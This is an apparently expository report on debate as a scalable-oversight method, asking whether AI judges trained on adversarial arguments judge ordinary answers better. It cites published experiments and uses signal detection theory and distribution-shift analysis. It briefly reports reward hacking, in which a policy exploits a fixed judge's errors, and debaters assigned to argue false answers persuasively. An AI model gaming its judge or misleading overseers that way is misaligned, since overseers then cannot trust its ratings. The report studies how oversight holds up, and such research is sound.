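# Whether a Judge Trained on Adversarial Arguments Does Better on Ordinary Questions

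## What is claimed when a judge is said to transfer from debates to ordinary questions?

In AI training, a judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better. Developers depend on judges because most questions come without an answer key. A language model writes a response, the judge rates it, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the judges are people, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the judge is a model. In both cases, errors in the ratings become errors in training, and they are hard to avoid once the model being trained knows more than its judge. Attempts to supervise such a model are called scalable oversight.

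In debate, which is one of these attempts, two AI systems argue against each other before the judge. Some versions of the proposal also train the judge on the arguments, many of which defend a false answer as persuasively as the debater can. This raises the question of whether the training also makes the judge better at ordinary questions, where nobody produced the question or answer to mislead it.

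In this report, the term "judge" includes reward models, which score responses as a stand-in for human preference, and verifiers, which check whether a given solution is correct. It excludes critics, which only point out errors in an answer for a judge or a person to weigh. The policy is the model in training, whose outputs the judge scores. A fixed judge is one whose weights stay the same while the policy trains against it. Fixed judges are known to be vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this on mathematics problems at Google DeepMind. When a fixed, weaker judge read single solutions, its scores rose during training while the share of correct final answers fell.

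### One contract question, argued and answered

Suppose a small company is ten months into an office cleaning contract and wants to know whether it can end the contract now. Clause 12 allows either side to terminate on sixty days' written notice, but under a schedule forty pages later, no notice takes effect before the end of a two-year minimum term. So the right answer is no, not for another fourteen months.

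In a debate, one debater argues for yes and another for no before a judge who has not read the contract. The debater for yes quotes clause 12 word for word and points out that the right belongs to either side. The debater for no quotes the schedule. The debater for yes replies that the schedule deals with prices and that the minimum term only fixes how long the discount lasts. The debater for no then quotes the schedule's opening line, which makes its terms part of the agreement. The judge picks an answer, and the debater who argued for it receives the reward. Every quotation is accurate, but the case for yes is misleading because it leaves out part of the contract and misreads the rest.

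Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues to the judge with no opponent. In the common version, the consultant has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer, and the judge may ask it questions. A consultant assigned to argue for yes quotes clause 12, and the schedule comes up only if the judge thinks to ask about exceptions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, treat consultancy as a simulation of the supervision that RLHF provides.

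Now suppose the office manager simply asks an AI assistant, which replies in one paragraph that clause 12 lets the company leave on sixty days' notice. The assistant overlooked the schedule; it had not been told to argue for yes. The judge, who may be the manager or a second model that checks answers before they go out, sees the same false conclusion supported by the same accurate quotation, but nobody quotes the schedule in reply. Practice on debates helps with this answer only if it taught the judge to look for the exception unprompted.

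### How the judge came to be trained

The proposal goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI. In the game it describes, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, honesty is the best strategy, and a person can supervise agents far more capable than themselves because the dispute narrows to a point simple enough to check.

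The judge does not need to learn anything in this scheme, as an analogy from complexity theory shows. Suppose the judge is a procedure that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that it stays feasible as questions grow. If it checks answers directly, it can settle the questions in the class NP, which are those with a short proof that it can verify. When two perfect debaters argue before it, a suitable polynomial-time judge can settle the questions in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in long board games, with all the added power coming from the debaters.

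The 2018 experiment also kept the judge fixed. Irving and colleagues trained a small image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels, then had two players take turns revealing six pixels to it, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4 percent of the time on random pixels. In the debate, the honest player won on 88.9 percent of images, even though the liar could choose the most promising of nine false digits. This tests transfer in the opposite direction from the one at issue here, since the judge trained on ordinary inputs and then met adversarial ones. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered across the digits, whereas successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. The errors an opponent finds are not a representative sample of those a judge makes by itself, so practice against an opponent may train a judge on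 only a narrow set of them.

Irving and colleagues avoided training the judge and players together because they thought this would assume that the truth is known at game time, and debate is supposed to work without that knowledge. They acknowledged that people might learn to judge better through teaching or practice, and listed this as one possible remedy for belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is already familiar.

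A later agenda, which Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham drafted for groups at New York University (NYU) and Anthropic, made training the judge a defining feature. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) quotes its outline, in which two debaters argue for assigned answers to a two-choice question. The judge trains extensively on questions whose answers the experimenters know, while the debaters train to persuade it. No fixed rules structure the argument. The judge reads the whole transcript and may leave the question undecided if neither side makes a full case. In Radhakrishnan's own experiment, versions of the language model Claude 2 served as both debaters and judge, and the judge learned by predicting the correct answer from the question and the two arguments.

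There were practical reasons to train the judge. Before the judge was trained, the debater picked up stock phrases that it liked, such as conceding that the correct choice might look right at first glance. Training the judge alongside the debater removed the problem. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk of October 2024, described an AI judge that believed a lone consultant about 90 percent of the time. Untrained model judges are still a weak point. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent but brought most of their model judges no comparable gain.

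The agenda's hoped-for transfer is wide but still confined to debates. In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described training judges on many domains where people can check the answers, then using them in one that is "significantly harder and more alien". He said that whether this works is a big open question. The judge would still hear two debaters in that harder domain.

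### The claim and two weaker ones

The further claim is that a judge trained on debates will misjudge fewer ordinary answers than an identical copy trained on the same number of ordinary answers. The debaters get cleverer as the judge improves. Both copies are told the correct verdict after each training example, and both are then tested on the same new set of ordinary answers.

The claim needs copy B because almost any practice with correct verdicts should help a judge somewhat, so an improvement over the untrained judge would not show that the adversarial part did anything. The "same amount of data" could mean the same number of verdicts or the same amount of text. In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so one debate could hold 600 words for a single verdict, several times the length of the assistant's paragraph about clause 12. Copy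 A therefore gets far more text if the copies are matched by number of verdicts, and far fewer verdicts if they are matched by text. An experimenter has to say which measure they used, and would do well to try both.

Two weaker claims are often made in place of this one. The first is that the judge improves on debates about questions it has not seen. The second is that it improves against debaters more persuasive than those it trained with. Either can be true even if the judge does no better on ordinary questions.

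| Claim | What the trained judge must judge | What it must beat |
|---|---|---|
| New debates | Debates on unseen questions, from debaters like those in training | The same judge before training |
| Stronger debaters | Debates from debaters more persuasive than any in training | The same judge before training |
| Ordinary questions | Single answers that nobody produced to mislead it | The same judge after equal training on ordinary data |

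Radhakrishnan's main result belongs in the top row because the judge saw debates throughout. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent over 50 training steps. He also proposed freezing the trained judge and continuing to train the debaters on a new task. That test would address the middle row, but even a clear success would leave the bottom row empty.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) claims that judges become more accurate when debaters are trained to win. Better debaters can raise a judge's accuracy by giving it better evidence, even if the judge has gained no skill. To show that the judge itself improved, one has to compare it before and after its own training, with the same debaters.

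"Transfer" can also refer to beliefs. Carro and colleagues had some participants read a debate and then answer a related question on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. They count this as transfer, although their own test gave no statistical support for a difference (p = 1.0). Even a statistically solid gain would show only that people had learned something about the topic, not that they had learned to judge.

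### How the debate game differs from everyday use

When a judge trained on debates is used on ordinary questions, its inputs differ from its training inputs in several ways. This difference is called a distribution shift.

Ordinary questions come without an opponent. In the contract debate, a debater with a reward at stake searched the whole document for the line that defeats the case for yes, and a judge can come to rely on that search. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. In two of them, the judge itself checked the answer much less often when a critic took part. Those judges had no debate training, but if debate training strengthens this habit, it will make a judge worse at questions where no critic is present.

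Debaters may be assigned sides or choose their own. Irving and colleagues let both agents pick their answers, even the same one, so that no one has to lie. The NYU and Anthropic agenda assigns sides because, Bowman argued, we shouldn't assume a model would pick the side its evidence best supports. Assigning sides ensures that the judge regularly sees well-argued falsehoods. An everyday assistant normally gives the answer it arrived at, and its mistakes may differ from those of an advocate with a bad case. Elasky and colleagues take an intermediate approach, in which the proposer defends its own solution and the critic is free to agree with it.

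The base rate, the share of answers shown to the judge that are wrong, also differs. It is one half by construction in a debate with two options and assigned sides, but it can be almost anything in ordinary use. The policy that Kenton and colleagues trained with debate peaked at about 75 percent correct on hard mathematics, so one answer in four was wrong, while an assistant that handles routine contracts may err far less. A judge trained on answers that are wrong half the time will reject too many good ones unless it raises its threshold, the amount of evidence of error it needs before it rejects an answer.

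Debates usually offer two options, while ordinary answers come as open text. When exactly one of two options is right, a flaw in the case for yes is evidence for no. The assistant's paragraph has no competing answer for its flaws to support, and it can be partly right, for instance correct about the sixty days but missing the minimum term. The judge therefore has to assess it against an absolute standard instead of comparing two options.

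The topics also differ, and so does what the judge can see. The NYU and Anthropic experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long stories, and hid the story from the judge. In Radhakrishnan's version, a program checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or not, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. A judge may learn to use those marks very well, but a paragraph about a cleaning contract would have none. In that case, the judge could open the contract and read it.

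### Three ways to use the result

How much these differences matter depends on what a developer does with the judge after training. Researchers have not always been clear about this use, and the forum post *What is the purpose and application of AI Debate?* complained of a lack of shared understanding of it.

The developer can keep the debates and, whenever a question is important enough, have two debaters argue it and the trained judge decide. Bowman had roughly this in mind for cases that need the highest reliability. He described a last resort, or a check on other methods, used by a small and heavily trained group of judges, and did not expect a product for ordinary users. He also expected such debates to be very long, since a successful case would come close to a proof. For this use, the judge must cope with new topics and stronger debaters. It can work even if the judge is mediocre at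 rating a single paragraph from the assistant.

The judge can also score single answers without any debaters, as a reward model or a verifier, which takes less compute. Bowman did not list this use, but much model training already works this way. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the closest condition is the one in which the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer. Transfer to ordinary questions matters directly here, because nothing else checks the answer before it is approved. A judge that learned from debates to look for missing exceptions would reject the wrong paragraph of advice to the cleaning company, while one that learned to wait for an objection would approve it.

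A judge that scores single answers may be used in two ways. It may check finished answers from a model that never trained against it, and these are fully ordinary answers. Or its scores may serve as the reward for training a policy. The policy's answers are ordinary at first, but training favours those the judge wrongly approves, so after enough steps they mislead the judge even though nobody intends it, as in the mathematics runs at Google DeepMind. Debate training might improve a judge in only one of these cases, so a good result in one does not show that the other would be good too.

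Finally, the developer can deploy only the trained debater. Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, the game can stop as soon as the agents have stated their answers. When the company asks its question, the former debater replies, "No, not for another fourteen months." No judge reads that reply, so the judge's skill with single answers doesn't directly affect it. The judge's past verdicts do affect it, because the debater learned from them which answers win. If the debater trained on questions that the judge had never practised, the quality of the debater's answers depends on how well the judge transferred to new debates.

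## Why might practice against clever arguments help on ordinary questions, and why might it hurt?

The assistant that overlooked the schedule and the debater assigned to argue for yes can write the same false sentence about clause 12. A judge that learns to catch it in a debate should also catch it in the assistant's paragraph, which is the simplest reason to expect transfer. But training rewards the judge only for correct verdicts on debates, and a judge can reach those verdicts in several ways. Some of them help on ordinary questions, some make no difference, and some hurt.

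### Dropping shortcuts, or learning the opponent's habits

A judge that has seen only ordinary answers may come to trust length, a confident tone or the presence of a quotation, because these often accompany correct answers. This shortcut produces decent verdicts without any check on whether the answer is true. Debaters can supply length and confidence for either side, so in debates these features stop predicting the correct verdict, and training should teach the judge not to rely on them. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar hope that training on questions people write to fool a model will make models less dependent on superficial patterns.

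The same weakness seems to make judges vulnerable to both ordinary explanations and deliberately persuasive ones. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models that read both images and text whether a given answer to a question about an image was correct. When shown only the answer, the judges rejected 42.4 percent of the wrong ones on average. Adding a plain justification lowered that rate by 12.7 percentage points, a step-by-step rationale by 13.8, and arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques by 12.5, so deliberate persuasion had no extra effect. The more rhetorical techniques also misled the judges no more than the drier ones. Apparently any coherent text that supported the particular answer could sway the judges, and an honest mistake usually comes with such text. A judge that learned to resist it in debates would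 therefore have practised a skill that ordinary questions also require. However, none of these judges had trained on arguments, so the study doesn't show whether such training would help.

The judge might instead learn to recognise its opponents. This could begin with stock phrases like those the Claude 2 debater picked up. If a phrase turns up mostly on the losing side, a judge can learn to vote against it without learning anything more about contracts.

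*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports a similar effect in image classifiers trained on images altered by a one-step attack, which uses the correct label to decide how to slightly change every pixel. The classifiers scored higher on attacked images than on untouched ones. The paper's explanation is that the alteration was so simple and predictable that a model could recognise it and infer the label from it. The effect vanished with attacks that did not use the correct label, although *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports it even with such attacks. A debater who knows that it has the false side may also leave traces that reveal the correct answer.

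Changing the judge's opponents would distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter can keep the same questions, use debaters from a different model family, and have a third model rewrite both sides' arguments in the same plain style. The judge should keep most of its gain if it has dropped its shortcuts, but lose it if it has learned its opponents' habits. The experimenter can also vary the length and tone of ordinary answers without changing their correctness, and check whether the judge's verdicts change.

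Even if the judge does drop its shortcuts, that could hurt it on ordinary questions. Suppose the assistant tends to write longer and more definite answers when it has found the relevant clause. A longer answer to an ordinary question is then more likely to be right, and a judge that has learned to ignore length can't use that evidence.

### Rare errors and limited capacity

Ordinary data contains few examples of the errors a judge misses. Suppose 5 percent of an assistant's answers are wrong and the judge overlooks 40 percent of those. A thousand ordinary answers then include about 20 errors that the judge overlooks. Perhaps two of those involve an exception buried in a distant schedule, which is too few to teach the judge much. A debater rewarded for misleading the judge will look for such cases and can supply hundreds of them.

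In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) discuss the view that adversarial training is the "ultimate" form of data augmentation and that the most confusing inputs are also the most helpful. Their experiments with image classifiers supported this view when training data was scarce. Classifiers trained on altered images did better on unaltered ones than classifiers trained without them, especially on handwritten digits. As the researchers added training data, the advantage shrank and then reversed.

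Practice against clever arguments might hurt because a judge has a limited number of parameters and training verdicts, and those used for learning to resist rare attacks are not available for learning to avoid common mistakes. *Robust Alignment* (2026) restates an earlier theorem about a simple statistical model in which one labelled example can be enough for good ordinary accuracy. Reaching the same accuracy under attack takes more examples, by a factor that grows roughly as √d/log d, where d is the number of input features. With too few examples, adversarial training may not even help against attacks. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports that it made image classifiers worse under attack when they trained on only 20 or 50 examples, but better when the training sets were larger.

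To tell the two accounts apart, the experimenter has to sort the judge's mistakes on ordinary questions by kind and by how common each kind is. If debates fill gaps in the judge's experience, the judge should make fewer of the rare kinds of mistake and about as many of the common ones. If debates use up the judge's capacity, it should make more of the common kinds, and this increase should be smaller in a larger judge or one with more training data. Overall accuracy combines the two effects, so it could stay the same even if both occur.

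### Checking a claim, or doubting everything

When both sides of a debate sound convincing, persuasiveness is a poor guide to which side is right. A judge that believes whatever it reads last does no better than chance, but it can do much better by checking the support for each claim. Debate training therefore rewards checking, and the judge may keep doing it when it works alone.

A judge can appear more skilled when it has only become more suspicious. If it rejects more answers of every kind, it also rejects more wrong ones, so its score improves on a test made up of misleading answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap between catching errors and judging well can be. Five language-model overseers reviewed restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. Each recommendation either met all the criteria or violated exactly one, and the overseers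 could always see a customer review that revealed the violation. The researchers varied only the assistant's account of the steps it claimed to have taken and whether each review was labeled with its restaurant's name.

The overseers rejected 99.3 percent of the bad recommendations with no such account and 100 percent with the most detailed one. But as the account grew longer, the most susceptible overseer went from rejecting 58 percent of the correct recommendations to 96 percent. In the trials without labels, about 60 percent of the wrongful rejections included the complaint that a review could not be matched to its restaurant. Labels removed that complaint, but some excess suspicion remained. Most of the effect came from three open-weight models, while two versions of Claude barely changed. The longer document was enough to make overseers more suspicious, even though nobody had trained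 them to be.

A developer can catch a judge that has become too suspicious by measuring how often it rejects right answers and by reading its reasons. Chen and colleagues found that when an overseer correctly rejected a bad recommendation, it named the violated criterion 98 percent of the time. In the contract case, a judge that checks should name the minimum term, while a suspicious one will say only that the answer seems incomplete. People who have trained to resist manipulation may also learn to distrust true claims along with false ones.

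### Separating discrimination from threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, quantifies this difference. In its simplest form, the judge reduces each answer to one number, x, the amount of evidence that the answer is right. For right answers, x follows a bell curve centred on +d′/2, and for wrong answers, one centred on −d′/2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so the model is called equal-variance. The judge accepts the answer when x exceeds a threshold c.

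The distance between the two curves, d′ (read "d prime"), measures discrimination. Two observable rates are enough to calculate both quantities. Let H be the share of right answers the judge accepts and F the share of wrong answers it accepts, and let z be the function that converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

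c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formulas to study when language models decide to act. A larger d′ means the judge separates right answers from wrong ones better. A positive c means the judge leans toward rejecting answers, and a negative c means it leans toward accepting them. Some researchers count rejections where these formulas count acceptances, which reverses the sign of c.

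When Cai and colleagues applied this analysis to their image judges, plausible explanations moved the average threshold towards acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45. The average change in d′ was between 0.04 and 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. The judges had become more lenient but could tell right from wrong about as well as before. Accuracy fell by less than two points because the more lenient judges also accepted more of the right answers. In that test, 96 of the 180 answers were wrong. If only 5 percent had been wrong, the same average rates of accepting right and wrong answers would have raised accuracy from about 75 to 84 percent when the answer came with a plain justification, even though the judges were catching fewer errors.

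Extra text made judges more lenient in one experiment and stricter in another without any training, so a judge's threshold for accepting an answer can shift easily. An improvement after debate training means little until the experimenter has ruled out such a shift, which requires measuring how often the judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends publishing both error rates for any deployed judge, measured against answers of known correctness.

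### An invented example with two judges

Suppose a debate-trained judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and rejects 90 percent of wrong ones, while an untrained copy accepts 97 percent of right answers but rejects only 60 percent of wrong ones. These rates are invented, and in this example they stay the same whatever share of the answers is right.

| | Trained judge | Untrained judge |
|---|---|---|
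| Discrimination (d′) | 2.56 | 2.13 |
| Threshold (c) | 0 | −0.81 |
| Accuracy when half the answers are wrong | 90% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy when 5% are wrong | 90% | 95.2% |
| Best threshold when 5% are wrong | −1.15 | −1.38 |
| Accuracy at that threshold | 97.0% | 96.2% |

In a debate-like test where half the answers are wrong, the trained judge wins easily. If both judges then assess 2,000 ordinary answers, of which 100 are wrong, the trained judge rejects 90 of the wrong answers but also 190 of the 1,900 right ones, so only 32 percent of its rejections are correct. The untrained judge accepts 40 wrong answers and rejects 57 right ones, which makes 97 mistakes against the trained judge's 200. Based on these totals alone, debate training appears to have done harm, since even a judge that accepted everything would make only 100 mistakes. The two judges make the same number of mistakes when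 about 19 percent of the answers are wrong.

The trained judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its threshold is poorly set. A threshold of zero is right when half the answers are wrong, but far too strict when only 5 percent are. When each judge uses its best threshold for 5 percent, both wrongly reject about 14 of the 1,900 right answers, but the trained judge catches 55 of the 100 wrong answers and the untrained one catches 38.

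At that setting the trained judge still accepts 45 wrong answers, which may be unacceptable. Maximizing accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but a company might consider accepting a wrong answer worse than rejecting a right one, for example if it led the company to end a contract illegally. If accepting a wrong answer is 19 times as bad, the best threshold for the trained judge is again zero, where debate training left it.

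The example also depends heavily on the equal-variance assumption. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes how to check it by asking the judge for confidence ratings, treating each confidence level as a separate threshold, and plotting z(H) against z(F) across them. If the variances are equal, the points fall on a line with a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that the evidence for right answers is more spread out than the evidence for wrong ones. The two judges in the example lie on a line with a slope of 0.58. If that were the true slope, the judges would differ only in their thresholds, and debate training would only have made the judge more cautious. One accept or reject verdict per answer isn't enough to determine whether that is the case.

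### Three kinds of shift

Moving the judge from debates to ordinary questions may change more than the base rate. Let x now stand for everything the judge sees, and y for the correct verdict, either "right" or "wrong". P_train and P_use are the probabilities during training and in everyday use.

In a *change in the inputs*, also known as covariate shift, the judge meets different material but the same material would still deserve the same verdict:

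P_train(x) ≠ P_use(x), while P_train(y | x) = P_use(y | x)

A judge might train on debates about short stories and then have to read paragraphs about cleaning contracts. The standard remedy is to weight each training example by P_use(x)/P_train(x), so that examples resembling the new material count for more. That ratio is hard to estimate for text. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* argues that existing methods can fail because whole texts carry too much information, and instead matches texts on a few features that explain the judge's errors. No weighting can help if the training set contains nothing like the new inputs, for example if it has only two-sided debates and the judge is then used only on single paragraphs.

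In a *change in the base rate*, or label shift, the share of wrong answers changes while right and wrong answers each look as they did before:

P_train(y) ≠ P_use(y), while P_train(x | y) = P_use(x | y)

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) is motivated by medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. In an epidemic, more patients have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms as before.

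In a *change in the right verdict*, the same input deserves a different judgment:

P_train(y | x) ≠ P_use(y | x), for reasons other than the base rate

A new base rate changes P(y | x), the probability of an answer given the evidence, wherever the evidence leaves room for doubt. Training labels can also mislead the judge. Suppose the debater arguing for yes, under pressure, retreats to the claim that the company may send its notice today. This is true, since the schedule only delays when the notice takes effect. But the experimenters' key still marks that debater's side as wrong, so the judge learns to reject a true statement that it should accept from an assistant. More debates labelled this way would make the judge more confident in the wrong verdict. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) analyses the equivalent problem in classifiers, where an attack changes what an input shows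 but the training label stays the same.

Kaushik and colleagues point out that language researchers usually assume, without saying so, that every question has one right answer and that only the inputs change. Neither assumption holds in general. Going from assigned-side debates to an office assistant probably changes the inputs, how often each answer is right (the base rate), and which answer is right for a given input. Only the change in base rate has a simple correction.

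### Correcting for a new base rate

The correction needs a judge that states a probability p that the answer is right, and whose stated probabilities were calibrated in training. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of such a judge have two parts:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln[P(x | right)/P(x | wrong)] + ln[P(right)/P(wrong)]

The log-odds that an answer is correct are the sum of two terms. The first is what the judge learned from the answer itself, which does not change under label shift. The second is the natural log of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. In training, half the answers were wrong, so this term was ln 1, or zero. In use, 95 percent are right, so it is ln 19, or about 2.94. The developer therefore adds 2.94 to the judge's log-odds that the answer is correct.

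Suppose the judge reads a paragraph and gives it a 30 percent chance of being right, or odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying those odds by 19 gives 57 to 7, a probability of 89 percent, so the judge should accept an answer that it would have rejected in a debate. After the correction, it rejects only answers to which it originally gave less than a 5 percent chance. In the equal-variance model, this correction lowers the threshold by 2.94/d′, which for the trained judge gives the −1.15 in the table.

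The developer may not know the base rate of wrong answers. Lipton and colleagues estimate it from the judge's verdicts, without labels for the new answers. In the invented example, the trained judge rejects 10 percent of right answers and 90 percent of wrong ones, so it rejects a share 0.10 + 0.80w of all answers, where w is the share that are wrong. If it rejects 14 percent of a new batch, w must be 5 percent. This works even with a biased judge, as long as the judge rejects right and wrong answers at different rates.

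If debate training's only harm were to make the judge too suspicious, adding a constant to the judge's scores would correct it. A constant would not help a judge that is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, or one that now gives both a probability near zero.

This method assumes that right and wrong answers each look as they did in training, which may not hold. To a judge that relied on rebuttals, an assistant's honest mistake may look much like a right answer. Suppose the trained judge catches only half of these mistakes, while still rejecting 10 percent of right answers. It will then reject 12 percent of the batch, and the formula will put the base rate at 2.5 percent, half its true value. The developer would then lower the threshold further, even though the judge is already missing more errors than expected. Conversely, if the judge has learned to expect verified quotations from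 whoever is right, ordinary right answers without them will look wrong, and a correction of 2.94 may be too small.

### What theory says about the cost of robustness

If the judge loses accuracy because it now relies on different evidence, recalibration cannot restore that accuracy. Image-classification researchers have debated since 2018 whether adversarial training must cause such a loss. The attackers they study usually make small changes to an input that don't alter its correct label, so the theory covers a much milder opponent than a debater.

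The best-known argument that the loss of ordinary accuracy can be unavoidable comes from a model by Tsipras and colleagues. Each input has one strong feature, which agrees with the correct label with probability p, say 95 percent, and many faint features, each barely related to the label. An average of enough faint features predicts the label more than 99 percent of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on them. But an attacker who can shift each faint feature slightly can make them all point to the wrong label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, however much training data is available, any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) under attack. With p at 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier that is 99 percent accurate on ordinary inputs gets at most 19 percent right under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95 percent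 right in both cases.

A judge might use one strong feature of an answer, such as a quotation that settles the matter, and several weak ones, such as tone, level of detail and how well the parts fit together. Because a debater can fake the weak features, a judge trained against debaters might learn to ignore them. But an assistant that is merely mistaken has no reason to fake them, so a judge that ignores them loses real information about the assistant's answers.

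*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs because the training data is finite, even when a perfect classifier exists and every adversarial example is correctly labeled. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) had already constructed a case of this kind.

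A small version of their linear example shows how correct data can do harm. Suppose the right output is 4 times one feature plus 0 times another, and neither feature varies in a small ordinary training set. A learner that prefers small weights sets both to zero. It then trains on an adversarial example in which both features equal 1 and the correct output is 4. The smallest weights that fit are 2 and 2, which brings the first weight closer to its correct value of 4 but moves the second away from 0. If the second feature has more than three times as much variance as the first on ordinary inputs, the learner's error on those inputs goes up.

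This account is more hopeful, because more data should shrink the loss, and the researchers found that it did on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Their remedy, robust self-training, uses an ordinary model to label a large pool of unlabelled images, then trains a new model to withstand attacks on the original and added images together. They proved that this removes the loss in linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 95.2 percent accuracy on untouched images, while a common form of adversarial training reached 87.3 percent. Robust self-training raised that 87.3 to 91.8 percent, and raised accuracy under attack from 45.8 to 58.5 percent. The effect on ordinary accuracy also depended on the kind of attack. When the attacker could only rotate and shift the images, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy slightly, from 94.6 to 95.0 percent.

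Recent work has not settled the debate. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the newest robust image models come closer to ordinary accuracy than early ones, but that the gap is still substantial, particularly on harder datasets. Researchers have also measured trade-offs in reward models.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a question closer to that of the trained judge, whether robustness learned on some tasks carries over to new ones, and proves that it does for one family of classification tasks. A simplified transformer attacked during pretraining can read clean examples of a new task from that family and, without further training, approach the lowest error any classifier could achieve under attack. In the simplest case, where the features vary independently, the best ordinary classifier weights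 each feature by its mean divided by its variance. Adversarial training adds a constant to every variance, and the constant grows with the strength of the attack. Weak but reliable features therefore lose influence, and accuracy on unattacked inputs can fall even with unlimited data.

Kumano found the same pattern with more realistic transformers and photographs of classes that were absent from training. On the Caltech-256 images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8 to 62.4 percent and lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.0 to 74.6 percent. On Tiny ImageNet, ordinary accuracy fell further, from 77.4 to 67.0 percent. This resembles a judge that gets better at debates on unseen topics but slightly worse at judging ordinary answers. It is evidence that one kind of transfer can improve while the other worsens, though only for images and only for tasks that resemble those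 in training.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, reached a more favourable result for classifiers that can draw a boundary of any shape. If the attacker can move an input by at most ε, the best robust boundary lies within a constant times ε of the best ordinary boundary when the ordinary boundary is smooth, and within a constant times √ε when it has corners. The harm from adversarial training therefore fades as the attacks get weaker. This is compatible with Kumano's result, in which the attack has a fixed strength and the harm persists. With finite data, the guarantee requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input features. A debater also chooses every word of its case, so ε is not small for a judge of debates.

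## What have debate experiments shown about trained judges and fixed ones?

### A judge that learned alongside its debater

Most debate experiments keep the judge fixed, but in a 2023 experiment Anthropic trained the judge in parallel with the debater, and the judge's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a simpler kind of debate than the dispute over the cleaning contract. Radhakrishnan reduced each QuALITY question to two options, the right answer and the most plausible wrong one. One model that could read the story wrote an argument for each option, and a judge that could not read it picked an answer. Each argument was an opening statement that tried to answer the most obvious objections in advance. The two arguments did not respond to each other, because debaters in Anthropic's earlier attempts had failed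 to engage with their opponents.

The debater and judge were trained on 1,586 questions. The judge computed its probabilities from raw scores ℓ_A and ℓ_B for the two answers, A and B. The argument for A received a reward of ℓ_A − ℓ_B, and the argument for B received ℓ_B − ℓ_A. A further reward from a preference model turned out to be unnecessary. The debater therefore learned only to persuade the judge, while the judge learned from the answer key.

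Radhakrishnan also trained a judge that saw the questions and answers but no arguments. On the 500 held-out questions, it scored 67.2 percent before training, 66.0 after 25 steps and 67.0 after 50. It beat chance, presumably because some wrong answers look wrong even to someone who hasn't read the story, but training did not improve its score on new questions. So the main judge's improvement came from how it used the arguments. Its lead over the judge without arguments grew from 5.9 points to 10.7. Every version of the judge read arguments from the same range of weaker and stronger debaters, so better arguments don't explain the gain.

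This is evidence that a judge can learn from debates and apply what it learned to new questions. The gain is modest, at 23 more correct verdicts per 500, and Radhakrishnan thought more tasks and more data would do the most to increase his confidence in the results. The new questions were also closely related to the old ones, because he drew the 500 at random from a dataset with several questions about each story. The judge may already have read arguments about some of the same stories.

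The test debates also had every feature of the training debates, including the marks on verified quotations. Radhakrishnan did not test the judge on single answers or train a comparison judge on them.

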